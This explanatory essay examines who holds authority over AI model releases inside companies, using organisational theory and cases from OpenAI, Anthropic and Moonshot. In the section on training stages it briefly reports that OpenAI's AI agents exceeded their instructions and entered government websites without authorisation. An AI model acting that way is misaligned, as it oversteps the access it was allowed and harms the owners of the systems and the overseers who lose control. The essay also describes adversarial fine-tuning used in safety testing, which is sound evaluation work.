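# Who decides whether an AI system is released: authority and conflicts of interest inside AI companies

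## What a deployment decision is and who takes part

A deployment decision is a decision about whether to make an AI system available to a company's own staff, selected customers or the public, and on what conditions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced one in the summer of 2025. It had built a language model, gpt-oss-120b, and a smaller version, and it planned to publish their weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone could then download, run and alter the models. OpenAI had already postponed the release once, in June. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it again, with no new date, to allow more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*.

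Waiting put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had made headlines in January with cheap open models and OpenAI had nothing comparable to offer. OpenAI's staff also disagreed about whether to publish weights at all. Altman had told Reddit users that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history, and that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded.

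To test what an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's testers trained it further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology, chemistry and hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), outside experts made 22 recommendations about the method, and the company acted on 11. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews risk evidence and advises the leadership, then concluded that even the altered model fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability in those fields. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August. The outside experts took part in the decision but could not have stopped it, because OpenAI was free to turn down their recommendations.

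### Where a company can hold a system back

A company can first intervene during training, by stopping a run, postponing it or changing what the model learns. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, removed hacking-related material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. Research staff make choices like Moonshot's, usually well before a release committee has anything to review.

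The next stage is internal use, when a company's own staff work with the model, often for AI research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before the public did. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, does not count internal use as deployment, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law still requires large developers to describe how they review risks before deploying a model or using it "extensively" inside the company, but it does not define "extensively".

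Outsiders see little of how companies use their models internally. When a public release goes badly, people complain, and companies often respond. Internal use has no such check, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs them. The matter has become pressing because staff at OpenAI and at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have debated keeping their strongest models internal for good. Mills (2026) described that debate in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and she traced some of the industry's most serious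 safety incidents to unreleased models.

A company can then give limited access to a few outsiders, such as vetted customers. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the request of the US government, and also gave the government its partners' details. Altman did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

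Public release usually means that people can use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface while it runs on computers the company controls. The company can therefore still tighten the filters, ban a user or shut the model off. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped its model GPT-6.1 Astra just before public release.

Publishing the weights gives away most of that control, and no later decision can restore it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and published the weights as a separate step in early November, as it had promised at the launch. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* confirms this sequence. The gap gave the company some days to watch the model in use, but anyone at Moonshot who found a problem in those days would have had to argue for breaking a public promise.

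The last stage is withdrawal. Anthropic disabled two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. TechCentral reported that the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some American organisations again two weeks later. The order could not have recalled copies of the models' weights if Anthropic had published them.

### Who takes part

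Titles vary and one person may hold several of these positions, but companies usually divide the work roughly as follows.

| Participant | Usual part in a release | What earns the position credit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sets the timetable, settles disputes, often gives final approval | Growth, funding, a lead over rivals |
| Product and revenue heads | Propose the release; choose features, price and launch date | Users, sales, launches on time |
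| Research heads | Build the model; divide staff and computing power between projects | More capable models, scientific standing |
| Safety team | Tests for dangerous behaviour and designs safeguards | Hazards found and fixed |
| Legal and policy staff | Check the law and contracts; deal with regulators | Lawsuits avoided, good relations with governments |
| Advisory committee | Reads the evidence and gives an opinion | A name for sound judgement |
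| Board of directors | Appoints and dismisses the chief executive; oversees risk; seldom rules on a single release | The company's long-term value and, at some AI companies, a public mission |
| Major investor or partner | Supplies money, computing power or customers; may hold rights by contract | Financial return, early use of the model |

The rewards favor launching a system over preventing harm. Sales from a launch appear in the next quarter's figures, but the safety team may find it hard to prove that a harm it prevented would have happened at all. Investors can add to the pressure to launch without taking part in the decision. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the model after raising money at a valuation of about $50 billion and ahead of a possible stock market listing. A delay would have come at an awkward time,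 though this does not show that investors influenced the release.

People's opinions can't be reliably inferred from the table. Beaumont reported that researchers voiced the concerns that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Legal staff can be the most cautious participants about a privacy claim and have no view on biological weapons. A government can also take part from outside the company, as one did with GPT-5.6, when it had a say over who got the model first.

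### Five powers that go by the name of review

Companies often announce that a model has been through a "safety review". The term can mean that reviewers had any of at least five powers: to be informed about the release, to make a recommendation, to delay the release, to veto it, or to reverse it.

Tarn, an invented company, plans to launch a health chatbot on Monday. On the Thursday before, Ines, who runs safety testing, finds that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a common painkiller in 6 of 400 test conversations. Marek, the head of product, wants to keep the launch date.

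If Ines has only the power to be informed, Marek has to give her the launch plan and the test results but nothing more, and the chatbot launches on Monday. If she has the power to recommend, she can write "do not launch until we fix the doses", and Marek has to consider it, but he can still launch on Monday.

If Ines has the power to delay, she can stop the launch for, say, ten working days, and Marek cannot overrule her in that time. After that, the chatbot launches even if the errors remain, unless someone with more authority steps in. If she has a veto, the launch is blocked until Marek fixes the doses, persuades her, or gets the chief executive to take the veto away.

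The power to reverse a release can be used only after launch. The chatbot goes live on Monday, complaints arrive on Wednesday, and Ines switches it off that afternoon without asking Marek, but she could not have prevented the two days of bad advice. If Tarn had published the model's weights, she could not have switched off the copies running on other people's machines.

In every version, Tarn can truthfully tell the press that the chatbot had a safety review. Someone in an advisory role can assess and recommend but cannot stop the decision. A decision right is a recognised power, held by a named position or body, to approve, block, delay or reverse a decision. Holding one decision right does not imply holding the others. For example, a safety officer may be able to switch off a live product but have no say over its launch. The strength of a right also depends on its terms and timing. A veto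 that requires Ines's signature is stronger than one that lapses if she doesn't object by Friday, and neither is much use if she doesn't get the test results until Sunday night.

### Two senses of conflict

Suppose Marek has to certify that the chatbot is safe, and he gets a bonus if it launches on Monday. He has a conflict of interest, which means that he has a duty to judge something and another interest in the outcome that could bias his judgment. He may well judge honestly, but other people have little reason to rely on his certificate. Tarn can remove the conflict by cancelling the bonus or by having somebody else certify the chatbot.

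Suppose instead that Marek certifies nothing. He is responsible for launches and Ines is responsible for accidents. Neither has two competing interests, but they will quarrel over Monday's launch, and they would quarrel just as much if they swapped jobs. This is a conflict between positions, meaning that two roles in one organisation have opposed interests, whoever fills them. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf built a theory of authority on conflicts of this sort. Disclosing bonuses or hiring more agreeable people would not resolve the conflict, so Tarn needs a rule about whose judgement prevails.

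Complaints often blur the difference between a personal financial interest and one that comes with the job. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety. That could mean that executives have their own money at stake, or that an executive's job is to bring in money, whoever holds it. Both can be true, and a safety researcher who owns shares in the company also has a conflict of interest.

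### Written rules and other evidence

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks, such as an AI system helping someone make biological weapons. It covers how the company tests for these risks, what safeguards they require and who makes the decisions. The testing organisation METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets each company choose its own standards (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

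Such policies show what a company has promised more reliably than how it decides. METR's survey found that all twelve policies had some provision for accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The provisions can also lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta's framework 25% for its public account of its governance because the framework names the stages "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide" but gives too little detail on which bodies are involved. Companies may also revise their frameworks, and Californian law lets them redact passages to protect trade secrets or security. A reader therefore has to check which version was in force when a decision was made and whether the company followed it.

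Court testimony gives more direct evidence of what happened. Witnesses speak under oath, opposing lawyers question them, and lawsuits bring out messages that their writers expected to stay private. But lawyers choose questions that help their side, and a witness may be describing a meeting from years ago, knowing how things turned out and with money or a reputation at stake.

Leaks are often the only evidence about a recent dispute. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, a large number for a story of this kind. But alarmed people have more reason to call a reporter than contented people do, so their accounts establish that the worry exists but are weak evidence of how common it is. Anonymity also hides the source's position, so readers can't tell whether the person attended the meeting or heard about it secondhand.

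Company statements have names attached, and Senate Bill 53 forbids materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Their omissions are the bigger problem. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". An outsider cannot learn from that statement who set the bar, who measured the model against it, or who could have released the model anyway. The model card for gpt-oss-120b is also a company statement. It is detailed and useful, but OpenAI wrote it to accompany a release it had already chosen to make.

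KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* describes a draft prospectus, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic warns buyers of its shares that AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers draft such warnings broadly because investors find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. A prospectus is much more reliable on who owns the shares and how many votes each share carries, because errors about these are easy to prove and expensive for the company.

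## Theories of authority and conflict inside organisations

Tarn, the invented company with the health chatbot, could give Ines, its head of safety testing, a veto that she never dares to use, or only the power to make recommendations, which the chief executive might always follow. Sociologists and economists have tried to explain why formal rights and actual influence differ, and when people in an organisation will fight over them. They wrote about governments, factories and listed corporations, so applying their arguments to AI releases takes some extrapolation.

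### Authority of an office and authority of a person

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (published in English in 1947), the German sociologist Max Weber defines power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever makes this possible. He defines authority more narrowly, as the probability that a particular group of people will obey a command. People obey out of habit, loyalty or self-interest, but Weber thought that a lasting system of authority also needs them to believe it is legitimate.

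In a bureaucracy, authority rests on the belief that the rules are legitimate. Staff obey an office-holder only on matters that the rules assign to the office, and the office-holder is subject to the rules too. Superiors appoint officials for their technical training and pay them a fixed salary. Officials record their decisions in writing and own neither their equipment nor their posts. If Tarn's rules require the signature of "the head of safety testing", Ines's successor in that post will have the same authority to sign as Ines had.

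Charismatic authority belongs to a person whom followers think exceptional. The leader calls disciples instead of appointing officials, assigns nobody a fixed area of responsibility, and intervenes case by case. Weber described such authority as "foreign to all rules". It is also fragile, because followers drift away from a leader who goes too long without success. (Weber's remaining type, traditional authority, rests on custom and matters less here.)

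Weber expected real organisations to mix the types of authority. He thought that even a bureaucracy has an unbureaucratic element at the top. In his view, the president of a large corporation is an official only in form, and a capitalist entrepreneur owns his position much as a monarch does.

The distinction predicts that the same written veto over releases will work differently in different companies. If staff obey the office, a chief executive who ignores the veto has visibly broken a rule. If they obey the person, they will tend to accept an exception because the leader made it, so the veto fails in the very dispute it was created for. A string of bad launches, however, should weaken a revered founder's authority more than a hired manager's, because the manager's right to give orders never depended on admiration.

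Weber also gave a reason to expect experts to gain influence whatever the formal rules are. He argued that a trained permanent official usually gets his way in the long run against a cabinet minister who is not a specialist, because the official knows the subject, remembers earlier cases and keeps the files. Weber thought only the entrepreneur had kept some immunity from control by experts. A safety team should therefore find it easier to influence a professional manager than a founder who understands the technology and the business as well as the team does.

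Two of his smaller observations bear on safety committees. He thought single heads were replacing committees as decision-makers because organisations needed quick and clear decisions, which a company especially wants just before a launch. He also noted that judges have rights to their posts that protect their independence, while an ordinary official's promotion depends on a superior's opinion. If Ruth, Tarn's chief executive, can promote or dismiss Ines, then Ines is in the official's position, even if her job is to judge.

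The American sociologist James Coleman complained that his colleagues had followed Weber for too long. His *Authority* (1981) starts from the subordinate, who gives someone else the right to control some of his or her actions and can take that right back. An employee may give up this right for a wage without caring about the employer's goals, in which case the employer has to monitor the work. A member of a movement gives it up in the belief that the leader's decisions will themselves serve the member's interests. Researchers may join an AI company for both reasons, wanting the salary and believing in its mission. Coleman's account implies that they may stop obeying or leave (the economist Albert Hirschman's "exit") over a release that seems to betray the mission, even if their pay has gone up.

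Coleman added that people who trust a leader personally are often unwilling to take orders from the leader's deputies. Staff might therefore accept a founder's assurance that a model is ready but distrust the same assurance from Marek, the head of product. They would have some reason for this distrust, because deputies use their authority to pursue someone else's goals, and their private interests can conflict with those goals.

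### Conflict that comes with the position

In *Class and Class Conflict in Industrial Society* (1959), the German-British sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf used Weber's idea of authority to replace Marx's theory of class. Marx had traced class conflict to the ownership of property, but Dahrendorf traced it to authority, which he thought more general because a factory has managers and people they manage whether a capitalist, a board or a government owns it.

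Dahrendorf's argument begins with what he called, following Weber, the "imperatively coordinated association", meaning any organisation in which some positions carry the right to give orders and others the duty to follow them, such as a state, a church, a company or a chess club. In each one he drew a single line between positions with some authority and positions with none, however many ranks there may be above it. A person can be above the line in one organisation and below it in another.

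People with authority in an organisation have an interest in keeping the existing distribution of authority, and the people under them have an interest in changing it. Dahrendorf called these interests latent because they belong to the job, whether or not its holder has noticed them. They become manifest when people are conscious of them and turn them into demands. Researchers can then find them through interviews.

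People with the same latent interests do not automatically organise. Dahrendorf listed technical, political and social conditions for them to do so. The technical conditions include leaders and a programme, and the political condition is freedom to form a group. The social conditions are that members can communicate and that they reached their positions by some regular route rather than by accident. Dahrendorf borrowed Marx's example of French peasants in the 1850s, who shared the same hardships but formed no organisation because they lived on isolated farms with poor communications. He also thought that opposing groups seldom form in an organisation that is new or changing radically.

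Staff at an AI company can communicate easily and can draw a ready-made programme from the literature on AI risk. Their freedom to organise depends on their contracts and on how the company treats critics. The theory suggests that collective demands would be more common at established companies that tolerate internal argument than at a start-up that doubles its staff every year, even if the start-up's releases are riskier.

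Once groups have formed, a company can regulate their conflict but cannot abolish it, because authority itself causes it. Dahrendorf thought regulation is effective only if both sides accept that the other has a real case, are organised, and agree on rules of procedure. He described three methods, which Tarn could use as follows.

- **Conciliation.** Representatives of Ines's and Marek's teams meet in a standing committee that can decide without going to anyone else. It has to be the only such committee, hear both sides, and bind both.
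- **Mediation.** A retired drug regulator listens to the two teams and gives advice that neither has to take.
- **Arbitration.** The regulator gives a ruling. Either the teams must ask for it but may reject it, or they may choose whether to ask but must then accept it.

Dahrendorf feared that if the teams had to both ask for a ruling and accept it, an outsider would come to dominate one of them and the conflict would be suppressed instead of regulated. By his definitions, an outside expert is at most a mediator if the company may turn down the expert's recommendations, as OpenAI's testers could with gpt-oss-120b.

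Higher pay would not end a conflict between positions in an organisation. Dahrendorf wrote that the root of industrial conflict would remain even if every worker owned a car and a house. He also warned that appeals to harmony make conflicts more violent. A company that answers objections by insisting that its staff all care about safety should therefore have angrier disputes than one that admits its teams want different things.

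Dahrendorf's theory is hard to apply to Ines and Marek, because the interests he described concern who holds authority rather than when a product launches. Ines and Marek both manage people, so both stand above his line between those who have authority and those who are subject to it. His theory most directly predicts a dispute over who ought to decide, between staff who have a say over releases and staff who have none. It does not by itself explain a quarrel between two department heads.

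### Conflict between colleagues

Critics have pointed out that authority in a modern company comes in degrees and that much conflict is between people of similar rank. Binns (1977), in *Ralf Dahrendorf*, argued that Dahrendorf's theory rests on a metaphysical assumption that authority comes first in the formation of opposing groups. Dahrendorf had already conceded part of this. He called the link between authority and conflict an assumption, to be judged by how much it explains, and accepted that his two-way division of authority was true by definition.

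Dahrendorf also admitted that some people fit on neither side. Engineers, lawyers, psychologists and other specialists advise managers but command hardly anyone beyond their own assistants. He could place them only at the margin of the ruling group, as its helpers. Safety teams consist largely of such specialists, so his theory is least certain about the people whose influence over releases is in question.

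The American sociologist Melville Dalton, who studied industrial plants from the inside, described the conflict between managers and specialist advisers in his 1950 article *Conflicts Between Staff and Line Managerial Officers*. "Line" managers ran production and gave orders, while "staff" specialists studied the work and advised on improvements. The specialists tended to be younger and more formally educated. They had to justify their salaries by proposing changes, which line managers tended to take as criticism of how they ran their departments. But the specialists needed line managers to adopt their ideas, and often needed their goodwill for promotion, so many compromised, for instance by overlooking minor breaches of the rules.

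If AI companies work like the plants Dalton studied, Ines may soften her report before anyone asks her to. She needs Marek's engineers to fix the faults she finds, and she may want a job in his department one day. The minutes would then record an agreement between safety and product without showing that she had conceded anything. Dalton studied only a handful of mid-century plants, but these pressures don't depend on what the plants made.

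Dalton's work supports Dahrendorf's belief that positions create conflicts, whoever fills them. But it is evidence against the idea that every such conflict is between people who have authority and people who don't, because differences in tasks, training and career prospects can also set people against each other.

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) treats a company as a coalition whose members, including managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers, want different things and bargain over what the company should do. The bargaining never produces one consistent set of goals. Companies manage this inconsistency by giving each department its own part of the problem, accepting results that are good enough, and attending to conflicting goals at different times. Cyert and March call this the "quasi-resolution" of conflict. Spare money and time, which they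 call organisational slack, help to keep the coalition together because nobody has to check whether the promises made to different members are compatible.

Tarn might promise investors in March that it will launch in autumn, then adopt a stricter testing standard in April. Nobody compares the two until September, when there is no time left to meet both. On this theory, serious disputes over releases should cluster when slack runs out, such as when a rival launches early or funding tightens. The September settlement will not last, because the same goals will conflict again next year.

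### Separating proposal from approval

Economists usually approach the subject by asking who gains or loses money from a decision. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided a decision into four steps: initiation (coming up with a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring and rewarding people's performance). The same people usually initiate and implement, so Fama and Jensen called those two steps "decision management". They called ratification and monitoring "decision control".

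"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) argues that when managers do not bear much of the financial result of their decisions, they may serve themselves. The result falls mainly on residual claimants, who receive whatever is left after the organisation has paid everyone else. In a corporation these are the shareholders. Organisations that survive therefore tend to separate the management of decisions from control over them, and no individual should have exclusive rights over both for the same decision. Auditors apply a similar principle when they recommend that a clerk who bills customers should not also record their payments.

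At Tarn, Marek would propose the launch and run it, while somebody else approved it and monitored it for harm. That person would also need a say in Marek's bonus, since monitoring in this theory includes rewards. If a company's safety team inspects a model before launch but the product team handles complaints and bonuses, only the inspection is independent of the product team.

Fama and Jensen argued that in a simple organisation, where one or a few people have the relevant knowledge, it can be cheaper to let them both manage and control decisions than to separate the two roles. The danger of self-serving behaviour is smaller if they also own most of the company. Size is only a rough guide to simplicity. A research university can be small and still complex, because its knowledge is spread among many specialists, while a mutual fund can be very large and simple. An AI company with a few hundred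 employees probably resembles the university. Its founder may understand the business thoroughly but not know what the biosecurity testers know, which weakens the case for letting the founder decide alone.

A complex organisation has a board that can appoint and dismiss the senior managers and set their pay. Fama and Jensen expected the board to include several of those managers, so that it could learn about each from the others, and to protect them from retaliation. The chief executive, for example, could not dismiss a manager on the board without the board's consent. Outside directors would arbitrate when managers disagreed. If the head of safety has neither a seat nor any such protection, the board will hear about safety mainly from the chief executive, whose decisions it is supposed to check.

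Fama and Jensen gave two explanations for a chief executive who appears to dominate an organisation. Sometimes control has broken down, and the organisation should then suffer in competition. More often, they thought, the executive is good at working with the controls. An outsider who sees a board approve every release can't tell which explanation is right.

The theory is seriously limited as a guide to safety because its controls protect the people who bear the financial result, while a dangerous release may hurt people who own no shares. A board could separate the four steps perfectly and still approve a launch that injures outsiders, if it expected revenue to exceed the cost of lawsuits and lost reputation. The theory also relies on competition to eliminate badly designed organisations, but this takes time, and investors can fund a young company through years of losses.

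### Formal and real authority

Fama and Jensen studied how organisations allocate rights to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the French economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole asked how much such rights are worth to someone who lacks information. They called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a principal holds formal authority, and an agent investigates and makes a recommendation.

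There are at least three possible projects, and at the start they all look alike. For Tarn, these could be launching the chatbot as it stands, launching it with dosage questions blocked, and launching it for doctors only. Ruth is the principal and Ines's team is the agent. Each project has a value to Ruth and a value to the team, but at least one would be so bad for each of them that neither would choose without knowing more. They can also do nothing, which is worth zero to both.

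| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The principal's profit from the project she likes best |
| b | The agent's private benefit from the project the agent likes best, such as job satisfaction or better career prospects |
| α | The fraction of B that the principal can expect if the agent's favourite goes ahead |
| β | The fraction of b that the agent can expect if the principal's favourite goes ahead |
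| E | The probability that the principal learns what all the projects are worth |
| e | The probability that the agent learns this |
| G(E) and g(e) | What it costs the principal and the agent, in time and effort, to reach those probabilities |

Both α and β lie above 0 and go up to 1, and they measure how well the two parties' interests agree. At 1, each is content with the other's favourite. The agent's wage is fixed, so it drops out of the comparison. The payoffs are then:

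Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

With probability E, Ruth learns what the projects are worth and picks her own favourite, which gives her B and the team βb. With probability 1 − E, she learns nothing. If the team has learned what the projects are worth, which happens with probability e, it proposes its own favourite. Ruth could overrule the team, but she accepts because its favourite gives her αB, which is better than nothing, and she has no way to find a better project. If neither side has learned anything, the project payoff is zero.

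It might seem that Ruth should make E as large as possible. But the team's knowledge affects the outcome only when Ruth lacks her own, so a small increase in e is worth (1 − E)b to the team per unit. The team keeps investigating until this gain equals the cost of a little more effort:

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Here g′(e) is the marginal cost, which rises with e. If Ruth checks more, E goes up and the left side of the equation, the reward for extra knowledge, shrinks, so the team stops investigating sooner. When E rises from 0.2 to 0.8, that reward falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

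Aghion and Tirole contrasted this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong. Closer checks on embezzlement, for example, reduce it. Safety work includes both situations. If Ruth checks whether the team ran the required tests, the team will probably run more of them, but if she redoes its search for unknown dangers and then follows her own conclusion, the team has less reason to search.

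Suppose that Ruth is informed with probability 0.2 and the safety team, independently, with probability 0.9. Ruth decides 20% of cases from her own knowledge. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only the team is informed and its view settles the decision, so the team has real authority in those cases even though Ruth has all the formal authority. In the other 8% (0.8 × 0.1), nobody knows. Ruth can use her own knowledge to overrule the team only when both are informed and disagree, and both are informed in just 18% of cases (0.2 × 0.9).

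The effect of extra checking depends on how burdensome effort is for the team. For example, let b be 11.25 and g′(e) be e/(1 − e), so that the team chooses e = 0.9 when E is 0.2. If Ruth hires her own analysts and raises E to 0.8, the team cuts its effort until e is about 0.69. Ruth then decides from her own knowledge in 80% of cases and from the team's in about 14%. Although she is four times as likely to be informed as before, the share of cases in which nobody is informed falls only from 8% to about 6%.

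In the model, the team may also withhold early information that would make Ruth's own investigation easier. The team can expect βb if she becomes informed and eb if she does not, so it gains from helping her only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9, even a team that would get 80% of its benefit from Ruth's favourite project would prefer to withhold the information. Giving the team the formal right to decide removes this motive, because Ruth can no longer use the information to overrule it. It also encourages the team to investigate harder. Aghion and Tirole cautioned that the result about openness may not hold if agents respond to money.

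### When launching is the default

These numbers all depend on the assumption that ignorance leads to inaction. A company with a public launch date may instead release the chatbot on Monday unless someone stops it. The 8% of cases in which nobody knows then become launches that nobody understands. At Tarn, a safety team that finds nothing lets an unexamined product through, rather than delaying a useful one as it does in the model.

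The default also affects who has real authority. The safety team has the 72% only because the example makes it the agent. If Marek's engineers had instead built the chatbot, knew it best and made the proposal, by the same calculation they would have the real authority, and Ines would have to persuade Ruth to interrupt a plan already under way. The example also assumes that Ruth learns things independently, which may not be true. If everything she knows comes from Marek, he effectively holds the 20% attributed to her.

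Deadlines give more power to whoever makes a proposal. In a version of Aghion and Tirole's model where the product will soon be obsolete, the principal spends less time checking proposals and is more likely to approve them. A principal who supervises many teams also loses control, because she has less attention for each. Both effects should give subordinates more real authority in a large company that launches often, even if its written rules don't change.

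### Where the predictions differ

In each theory, a written right does not guarantee influence, but the theories predict different results if a company changes its people, its pay or its rules.

| Change at Tarn | One prediction | A rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A hired manager replaces a revered founder | Weber: written release rules start to bind, because nobody can rely on personal devotion | Dahrendorf: the struggle over who decides continues, because the positions have not changed |
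| The chief executive hires her own technical advisers | Fama and Jensen: approval becomes more independent of the people proposing the launch | Aghion and Tirole: she gains control, but the safety team searches less and may share less |
| Safety staff receive a large block of shares | Fama and Jensen: their decisions move closer to what shareholders want | Dahrendorf: staff without a say over releases still want one |
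| The safety team gains a veto | Aghion and Tirole: the team investigates harder, because nobody can overrule it | Dalton, and Cyert and March: the team bargains with the veto and gives way on some launches to keep other departments' cooperation |

The prediction about shares matters most when a launch is profitable for the company but dangerous to others, because an arrangement that meets Fama and Jensen's standard would then not meet the public's.

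The theories also give different explanations for a safety team that nobody ever overrules. The chief executive may follow the team's advice because she knows less than it does, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. The team may recommend only what it expects her to accept, and Aghion and Tirole warned that such self-censorship would distort any count of overrulings. It may have made concessions before the meeting, as Dalton's specialists would have. Or there may have been no disagreement, because everyone had come to regard the warning signs as normal, which is how the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the team's early drafts as well as its final recommendation, and would need to know what the chief executive had already learned from other people when she read it.

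## OpenAI, 2022 to 2023: the Deployment Safety Board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2022 and 2023, two boards had some authority over what OpenAI released. The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with its investor Microsoft, reviewed powerful models before launch, but Microsoft launched at least one model without waiting for its review. The board of directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent oversaw the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

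Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission by building a profit-making company. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. The jury's role was advisory, but according to WMOT (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its unanimous finding and dismissed the case. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

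The witnesses spoke under oath, but neither the judge nor the jury decided whether their accounts of Altman were true. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), the judge had also told the lawyers that the safety risks of AI were not on trial. Releases came up mainly as evidence about whether Altman was honest, so the testimony is an incomplete record of how OpenAI approved its models.

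### What the safety board could do

Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board to the British government in October 2023, in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required them to. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold had to go to the board before its first release or its use in another product. Staff at both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including any tests in which people deliberately attacked it. The review also examined what the model could do. Microsoft said that several models, including GPT-4, had been through this process, and that it then reviewed its own products separately.

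Microsoft did not say who sat on the safety board, how it reached decisions, or whether it could stop a launch. The board plainly had one of the five powers that companies call "review", the power to be informed. It presumably also gave opinions, but there is no good evidence that it had a veto.

The design had two weaknesses, whatever the board's powers were. First, whoever decided whether a model had reached a threshold could have more power than any reviewer, because the board could not object to a model it never saw. Second, Microsoft helped run the reviews but also wanted OpenAI's models for its own products, including the search engine Bing.

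### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft had helped create the safety board, but it released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the court about this release, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). Her team prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses people at many tasks.

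Campbell conceded that the model did not present a huge risk. She objected to the precedent because OpenAI would need reliable habits by the time its models became dangerous. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, made a similar point as an expert witness for Musk. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, Piedmont Exedra reported.

Her concession makes the India release weak evidence of what either company would have done with a model it considered dangerous, because people skip checks most readily when little seems to be at stake. But a review is meant to determine whether a model is low-risk, and Microsoft launched before the safety board had done so. It is unclear from reports of her testimony whether anyone at OpenAI approved the release in advance. TechCrunch nevertheless counted the release among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

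### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board learned of the launch from Twitter. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Shivon Zilis, another director, testified that she was upset that Altman had released ChatGPT without involving the board. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children, which is a reason to treat her testimony with caution, but she and Toner agree on this point.

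"The board" in these complaints can only mean the outside directors, because Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were directors too. Fama and Jensen expected executives with board seats to keep the other directors informed, but having three executives on OpenAI's board did not ensure that the outside directors heard about the company's most important launch.

None of these witnesses said that a rule required the directors to approve individual products, and such a rule would be odd at most companies. They complained that nobody told them. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, Toner testified that the directors were more concerned about Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors than about ChatGPT's safety. But ChatGPT helped to turn a research organisation into a consumer business, and directors who oversee a charitable mission would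 normally expect to discuss such a change beforehand.

### The exemption that the lawyers had not given

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified about the safety board in a video deposition that the court saw on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman's statement was true, and she said "No." Peters (2026) reported the exchange in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*.

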